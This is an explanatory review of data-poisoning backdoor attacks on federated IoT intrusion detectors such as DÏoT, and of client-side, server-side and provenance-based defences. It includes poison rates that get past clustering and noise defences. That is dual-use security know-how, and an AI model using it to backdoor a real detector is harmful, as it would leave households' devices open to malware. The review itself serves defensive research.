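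Two checks keep the rate down. The gateway leaves out any traffic that its current model flags as anomalous, and the server may reject models that differ from the others. To test the first check, Nguyen and colleagues took 7,688 windows of traffic from five types of device and added malicious packets until the detector raised an alarm. On average, it did so when the rate reached 36.7%, or about 27% of all packets. DÏoT raises an alarm only when more than half the packets in a window look anomalous, so some benign packets must have looked anomalous too, probably because they followed malicious ones. An attacker can make the malicious traffic less conspicuous by sending it when the device is busy.

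### What the attack achieved

The normal traffic came from 46 devices, 18 in a smart home and 28 in an office. The malicious traffic came from five devices infected with Mirai and covered 13 types of activity, such as scanning for new victims and flooding a target with requests. Nguyen and colleagues divided the traffic of each device type among simulated gateways, with about 3,000 packets each.

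In a test with 100 gateways, 20 had a compromised device with a poisoned data rate of 35%. About 21,000 of the 321,000 training packets (6.5%) were malicious. The averaged model then classified all the test traffic, both malicious and benign, as normal. The attack fell short of full success only when 5% or fewer of the gateways were affected.

The server had no defence in that test. In another, with 25 of 100 gateways affected, the server sorted the models into two groups by the distances between them and discarded the smaller group. This removed the poisoned models when the poison rate was 30%, so it would presumably have stopped the 35% attack too. It failed when the rate was 20%, and after three rounds of training the model accepted all the malware traffic. An attacker who expects this defence therefore has to use less poison, but can still succeed.

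A second defence shrank unusually large updates and added random noise to the averaged model. At a poisoned data rate of 20%, the backdoor still worked every time after four rounds. The highest noise level instead hurt the detector, which then recognised only 94.2% of benign traffic as normal.

Each simulated home used a share of the recordings from the same devices, so the homes were probably more alike than real ones. Larger differences between unpoisoned models would make a poisoned one harder to detect.

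### What the suggestion of 2020 requires

Nguyen and colleagues raised "the possibility of utilizing existing poisoning defenses for centralized learning" on the gateways, citing Manwani and Sastry, Natarajan and colleagues, and work on ANTIDOTE. They tested none of these methods, so apart from attributed measurements, the rest of this subsection is inference from the methods' designs.

The best argument for cleaning the data at the gateway is that the gateway is assumed to be honest and to have access to the data. It can examine every packet and identify the device that sent it, whereas the server can only compare models. However, an attacker who takes over the gateway can switch the cleaning off. A gateway also handles traffic from only one home, which may have no honest camera to compare with a compromised one.

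A corrected loss weighs examples labelled positive against those labelled negative, but DÏoT treats all its training data as "normal", so one group is empty. A classifier that called everything normal would fit the data perfectly. The operator could instead train a classifier on labelled malware traffic, but it might miss new malware.

Natarajan and colleagues' correction assumes random label noise, which would leave some malicious packets correctly labelled. Here, every malicious packet is labelled normal, and the correction fails at that flip rate.

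Outlier methods need no labels, and Mirai's packets look unusual to a clean model. But ANTIDOTE works on traffic volumes, which have meaningful medians and spreads, while DÏoT turns packets into symbols with no natural order. A gateway would have to look for outliers in something else, such as the model's prediction error for each packet. This filter would also remove some benign packets that follow malicious ones. It would have to use an old, clean model to score new traffic, because a model that had already learned the malware's traffic would predict it well.

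**A known or bounded noise rate.** Assuming that fewer than half the homes have a compromised device does not limit how much of any one home's data is poisoned. The measured alarm limit of 36.7% gives a rough bound, but it varied between windows and would rise as the model learned to accept the malware.

Discarding the same share of packets at every gateway would waste a lot of good data. Suppose 20 of 100 gateways have a poisoned data rate of 35%, and every gateway discards the 26% of its packets that fit the model worst, which is enough to remove all the poison at an affected gateway. The 80 clean gateways would then discard about 62,000 good packets, while the other 20 would remove 21,000 poisoned ones. The discarded good packets would be the least typical ones, so the detector would probably raise more false alarms when similar traffic appeared again.

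Even knowing the poisoning rate doesn't guarantee safety. If an attacker supplies a share ν of the traffic, the poisoned data rate is ν/(1 − ν), and on average the attacker can move a centroid detector by at most that many radii. At a rate of 20%, the limit is a fifth of the radius. DÏoT's neural network has no such guarantee, and at the same rate, with a quarter of the gateways affected, it accepted all the malware.

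A gateway could exclude traffic from training more readily than it raises alarms, since a false alarm bothers the household, while leaving out a harmless window loses only a little data. It might therefore exclude any window in which a tenth of the packets look odd, which would force the attacker to use much less poison. But this rule would not distinguish poison from genuine change. It would also exclude the new traffic after a firmware update, so the detector would keep raising alarms about a harmless camera.

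Comparing traffic across homes can help distinguish an update from an attack, because an update should eventually reach every camera of the same model. But if the manufacturer releases the update in stages, only a fifth of the homes might show the new traffic at first, and an attack on a fifth of the cameras would look the same.

### Label flips in IoT data

Many studies of poisoned IoT data flip the labels on network traffic, so they are closer to the noise-tolerance literature than to the attack on DÏoT. *Robustness Evaluations of Sustainable Machine Learning Models against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) did this with centralised training on two datasets, ToN_IoT and UNSW-NB15. On ToN_IoT, three of the four models were over 99% accurate with clean labels. Randomly flipping 5% of the labels reduced their accuracy to about 95%, flipping 10% reduced it to about 90%, and flipping 20% reduced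 it to about 80%. The paper concludes that these models are not robust to any level of poisoning.

The lost accuracy closely matches the flip rate, which could be because the test labels contained the same flips. A perfect classifier scored against such labels would lose accuracy equal to the flip rate. If 35% of the records are attacks and the flip rate is 5%, it would have an accuracy of 95%, a detection rate of 91.1% and a false-positive rate of 2.8%. The reported figures for the neural network are 95.1%, 91.3% and 2.8%. At a flip rate of 20%, the same calculation gives a detection rate of 68.3%, which is the figure reported for one of the other models. The paper does not make clear whether the test labels were clean, so these results are weak evidence that the models themselves got worse.

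*Poisoning Attacks in Federated Edge Learning for Digital Twin 6G-enabled IoTs* (Ferrag, Kantarci and colleagues, 2023) studies centralised and federated training on Edge-IIoTset, which contains normal traffic and 14 types of attack. The attacker relabels normal traffic as an attack, the reverse of what happens in DÏoT, so the damage is false alarms rather than missed malware. When 60% of the normal traffic was relabelled in centralised training, all three neural networks went from recognising all normal traffic to recognising none. A learner should do this when most examples of a class carry the same wrong label. A corrected loss could in principle reverse the damage if the flips were random and the defender knew the flip rate.

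Their best-known federated result, a fall in accuracy from 94.18% to 30.04%, comes from the last of ten rounds, with seven of the ten clients malicious and uneven data. The last two rounds of each test show how much the results depend on when training stops.

| Client data | Malicious clients | Accuracy in round 9 | Accuracy in round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0 of 10 | 94.91% | 94.93% |
| Even | 3 of 10 | 20.91% | 94.33% |
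| Even | 7 of 10 | 7.55% | 85.98% |
| Uneven | 0 of 10 | 94.17% | 94.18% |
| Uneven | 3 of 10 | 93.70% | 94.00% |
| Uneven | 7 of 10 | 93.99% | 30.04% |

With three malicious clients, the final model was nearly as accurate as without an attack. But when data was evenly distributed across clients, accuracy had been only 21% one round earlier. The attack therefore made training unstable, and accuracy after a single round can greatly understate or overstate the harm. When the models only had to distinguish normal traffic from attack traffic, final accuracy was 100% even with seven malicious clients.

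*AntiFLipper* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study of federated intrusion detection by Lavaur, Busnel and Autrel for the finding that the effect of label flips depends on how the data is distributed among the clients.

### Cleaning on the client

The defence closest to the suggestion of 2020 is FLIFRA, which Anley, Genovese and colleagues (2025), in *FLIFRA*, designed for IoT security. Each client runs an isolation forest, a standard outlier detector, before training. The forest splits the data at random values of random features until every point is alone. Unusual points end up alone after few splits. If a point takes h splits on average and c is the typical number, its score is

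s = 2^(−h/c).

A typical point scores 0.5, and one that needs only half as many splits scores 0.71. The client discards the fixed share of its data points that score highest. The description sometimes refers to filtering model updates, but the algorithm filters data points. The server then compares each client's update with the median of all the updates and gives less weight to clients whose updates repeatedly differ from it.

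Anley and colleagues also tested the server's part alone, which shows what the client filter adds. The table gives the F1 score on the BoT-IoT data set. F1 combines precision and detection rate.

| Malicious clients | Plain averaging | Server's part alone | With the client filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92.0% | 95.1% | 96.4% |
| 20% | 88.8% | 92.9% | 94.9% |
| 30% | 85.7% | 90.9% | 94.1% |
| 40% | 82.7% | 89.4% | 92.9% |

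The filter adds between 1.3 and 3.5 points, and more when there are more malicious clients. However, the threat model gives the attacker full control of the malicious clients, including their data and updates, so the attacker has no reason to run the filter on them. The measured gain therefore seems to depend either on malicious clients filtering out their own poisoned data or on the filter removing ordinary outliers from honest clients' data. With honest gateways, as in DÏoT, the filter would at least run as intended.

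An isolation forest would probably remove too little poisoned data in a federated IoT network. Anley and colleagues tried discarding 1%, 2% and 5% of the data. If a gateway has 3,000 benign packets and 600 malicious ones, its poisoned data rate is 20%. Even a perfect filter that discarded 5% of the packets would remove only 180 malicious ones and leave a rate of 14%. That is within the range that Nguyen and colleagues describe as workable for an attacker facing the clustering defence, which is above 10% and up to 20%. An isolation forest might remove fewer malicious packets than a perfect filter, because malware that repeats nearly identical packets forms a dense group, and random splits take longer to isolate points in a group.

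The filter also takes time, which matters on a small gateway. On BoT-IoT, a round took 2.2 minutes with FLIFRA and 1.2 minutes with plain averaging. FLIFRA needed 40 rounds instead of 50, but its total still comes to 88 minutes, compared with 60 for plain averaging.

Uneven data seems to do less harm to a client filter than to a server that compares clients, since the filter judges each home's traffic against what is normal for that home. When Anley and colleagues made the data more uneven, accuracy on BoT-IoT fell from 95.0% to 90.0% with the server's part of the defence alone, and from 96.2% to 93.0% with the client filter added. But a local filter has little data to learn from. It may discard legitimate activity that is rare in one home and common elsewhere, or keep malware that makes up a large share of one home's traffic.

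Another approach is to repair labels instead of deleting data. FedCorr does this in federated learning when some clients have noisier labels than others. Rahman and colleagues point out that this aim differs from finding clients that deliberately change labels and may give false information about it. DÏoT's gateways would not give false information, but they have no labels for FedCorr to repair.

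### Filtering on the server

A server can look for signs of false labels in the clients' updates, but a malicious client's update may look much like an honest one because the client runs the ordinary training code on false labels. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020) notes that an attacker who flips labels doesn't need to know the model's architecture or loss function.

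Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2022), in *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning*, found the difference in the network's last layer, where each class has its own output. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient at the output for class i is

pᵢ − yᵢ,

where pᵢ is the predicted probability of the class, and yᵢ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. Suppose a model gives an attack packet a 70% probability of being an attack and 30% of being normal. With the correct label, the gradients are −0.3 for "attack" and +0.3 for "normal". With the flipped label they are +0.7 and −0.7, so honest and malicious clients push the same two outputs in opposite directions.

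In one of their tests, the same client trained once on correct labels and once with cats relabelled as dogs. The two complete updates were almost identical in size, and the angle between them was only 0.41 degrees. For the parameters of the cat and dog outputs alone, the angle was 115 degrees. Their defence, LFighter, therefore picks the two outputs with the largest gradients, sorts the clients into two groups by those gradients, and discards the group that is smaller or more tightly packed. LFighter forms more groups if each client has only one class of data.

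In AntiFLipper, every client measures how accurately the current model predicts its local labels and reports the result to the server. A client with flipped labels should report a low accuracy, but so should an honest client with difficult data. Suppose the model classifies 90% of scans and 50% of password attacks correctly. A client whose data is 20% scans and 80% password attacks should then report an accuracy of 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50% = 58%. The server calculates this expected accuracy from all the clients' reports and treats a client as suspicious only if its reported accuracy is lower. It also checks whether the client's last layer moved in a different direction from the others'.

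Rahman and colleagues compared the two defences on the CIFAR-10 photographs, with 8 of 20 clients flipping all their labels. Plain averaging was 42% to 44% accurate in all three settings.

| Client data | Defence | Accuracy | Attackers found | Honest clients excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | LFighter | 73.2% | 100% | 0% |
| Even | AntiFLipper | 73.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Moderately uneven | LFighter | 59.0% | 46% | 8% |
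| Moderately uneven | AntiFLipper | 72.0% | 100% | 0% |
| Very uneven | LFighter | 41.6% | 21% | 28% |
| Very uneven | AntiFLipper | 49.1% | 96% | 0% |

Uneven data makes server-side filtering less effective because honest clients then differ from one another too. LFighter did well when the data was even, but slightly worse than no defence when it was very uneven. AntiFLipper accounts for the mix of classes, but attackers who hold most of the examples of a class can hide because their own reports determine what the server expects for that class. When the attackers reported results on their original, correct labels and the data was very uneven, AntiFLipper found only 1 of 24 attackers across three runs.

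In *Honest Score Client Selection Scheme* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a quarter of 20 clients relabelled handwritten 5s as 8s. Existing robust methods of combining updates withstood this attack only when the clients had similar data. The paper proposes that the server test each client's model on clean examples from every class, but having such examples is a large advantage. *Federated Learning based on Defending Against Data Poisoning Attacks in IoT* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2022) reports a success rate of 100% for a defence with trusted test data and 40% to 85% for one without. Despite the title, the tests of both defences used pictures of clothes and traffic signs.

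Tests on IoT traffic also show encouraging results against label flips. According to *Adaptive graph attention-based federated learning for IoT intrusion detection*, a 2025 system called FedKD-IDS reached 79% accuracy on N-BaIoT, a collection of botnet traffic, when half the clients flipped labels, compared with 19.86% for an earlier method. The same paper reports that Fed-LSAE, which uses autoencoders to exclude suspicious clients, reached about 98% on two IoT data sets, but Anley and colleagues say its performance drops when client data is uneven. In *Defense strategies in federated learning against adversarial attacks*, Rezaei, Taheri and Nowroozi (2026) flipped the labels expected to do the most damage and found that the most robust defence was the trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme values of each parameter.

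Voting can also help. In *BRFID* (Muallem, Kausar and colleagues, 2026), three clients each trained 100 decision trees on network traffic, and the trees were combined by majority vote instead of by averaging parameters. One client flipped up to 60% of its labels. Its own accuracy fell to 84.33%, but the combined accuracy never dropped below 99.94%, because the other two clients' 200 trees outvoted it. This was a single run on ordinary network data. The 84.33% is also hard to explain if the client flipped a random 60% of all its labels, since a good learner should then get almost everything wrong. It would make more sense if the flips mainly affected attack traffic, which is about a fifth of the data.

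Muallem and colleagues suggest that a server could spot the malicious client by its poor accuracy on a shared test set. This would not work against the attack on DÏoT, because the poisoned model still recognised all benign traffic. LFighter would also have less evidence to use, since it relies on honest clients to counteract false labels with correctly labelled examples of the same class, and honest gateways have no Mirai traffic. AntiFLipper's reports might help early on, because the current model would predict an affected gateway's malware traffic badly. But it would also predict traffic badly after a firmware update, and the signal would fade once the model had learned the backdoor. These are inferences, since none of the three defences was designed for a detector that learns only normal traffic.

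Excluding a whole client whose data is mostly good can also reduce accuracy. When each attacker in Rahman and colleagues' tests flipped only a quarter of its labels, AntiFLipper still found every attacker, but its accuracy was 72.1%, compared with 73.6% for plain averaging. Losing the excluded clients' correct labels hurt accuracy more than removing their false ones helped. An honest gateway with one compromised device is in a similar position, so removing the bad packets would be better than excluding the whole home, if the gateway could identify them.

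### Filtering by device of origin

Provenance, the record of where data came from, can be used to judge data in larger groups. *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments* (Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a regulator who installs sensors around factories to learn how emissions affect air quality. A factory manager could release a harmful chemical near the sensors on days when the air will be clean, to keep the model from associating the chemical with pollution. The manager can influence the readings but cannot change the record of which sensor produced them if the sensors sign their data cryptographically.

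The defence extends RONI, which tests single examples by their effect on the model, to all the data from one source:

1. Group the training data by sensor, factory or another feature of its origin.
2. Train one model with a group and another without it.
3. Compare both models on trusted data.
4. Discard the group if the model does better without it by more than a set margin.

The effects of poisoned examples from one device add up, so the defender can detect them more easily by testing the examples as a group than one at a time. Testing in groups also takes far fewer rounds of training. To set the margin, the defender repeats the comparison with groups of trusted data and measures how much the results vary by chance.

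In a test on artificial data with two features, the defence used 300 trusted examples and improved the final classifier even when 7 of 10 devices were compromised. In a related test with two poisoned devices, it needed at least 100 trusted examples to help at all, and with 380 it did almost as well as a perfect filter.

Without trusted data, the defender has to set aside part of the untrusted data for the comparison. Each device's own examples are left out when it is judged, so that they can't bias the result in its favour. Baracaldo and colleagues tested this version on images of handwritten digits with the gradient-based poison of Biggio and colleagues. It helped when less than 25% of the data was poisoned, but at 25% it did no better than no defence, although they write elsewhere in the paper that it still helps at that level. The limits of 70% and 25% come from different data and attacks,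 so the difference between them is not an exact measure of the value of trusted data.

Two compromised devices can protect each other when there is no trusted data. Baracaldo and colleagues simulated this with one feature, x, and a true boundary at 0, above which examples are mostly positive. They added 40 examples from device A at x = 5 and 40 from device B at x = 2.5, all falsely labelled negative, to 200 honest examples. Training on all 280 moved the boundary to 4.54. B's examples lie below this, so the poisoned model also classifies them as negative, matching their false labels.

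When the defender tests device A, removing its data moves the boundary back towards 0. The model improves, but its predictions now conflict with B's false labels, which are still in the comparison data. Its measured accuracy falls from 89% to 78%, so A's data appears useful and stays in. A similar trick can make an honest device look malicious. The proposed fix is to retest every device whenever the defender finds a bad one. In this example, the defence can still catch B, and retesting A would then exclude B's false labels. The number of tests can grow with the square of the number of devices, although checking the most suspicious ones first reduces the work.

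A home gateway can already identify which device sent each packet, so provenance suits DÏoT well in that respect. The comparison is harder because the backdoor did not change how the model handled benign traffic, so a test on benign traffic alone would not detect a poisoned device. The operator would have to include malware traffic in the trusted data and reject any contribution that made the model more likely to accept it. This should work for Mirai, which researchers have recorded in detail, but it could miss a backdoor for new malware because the operator would have no recordings to test.
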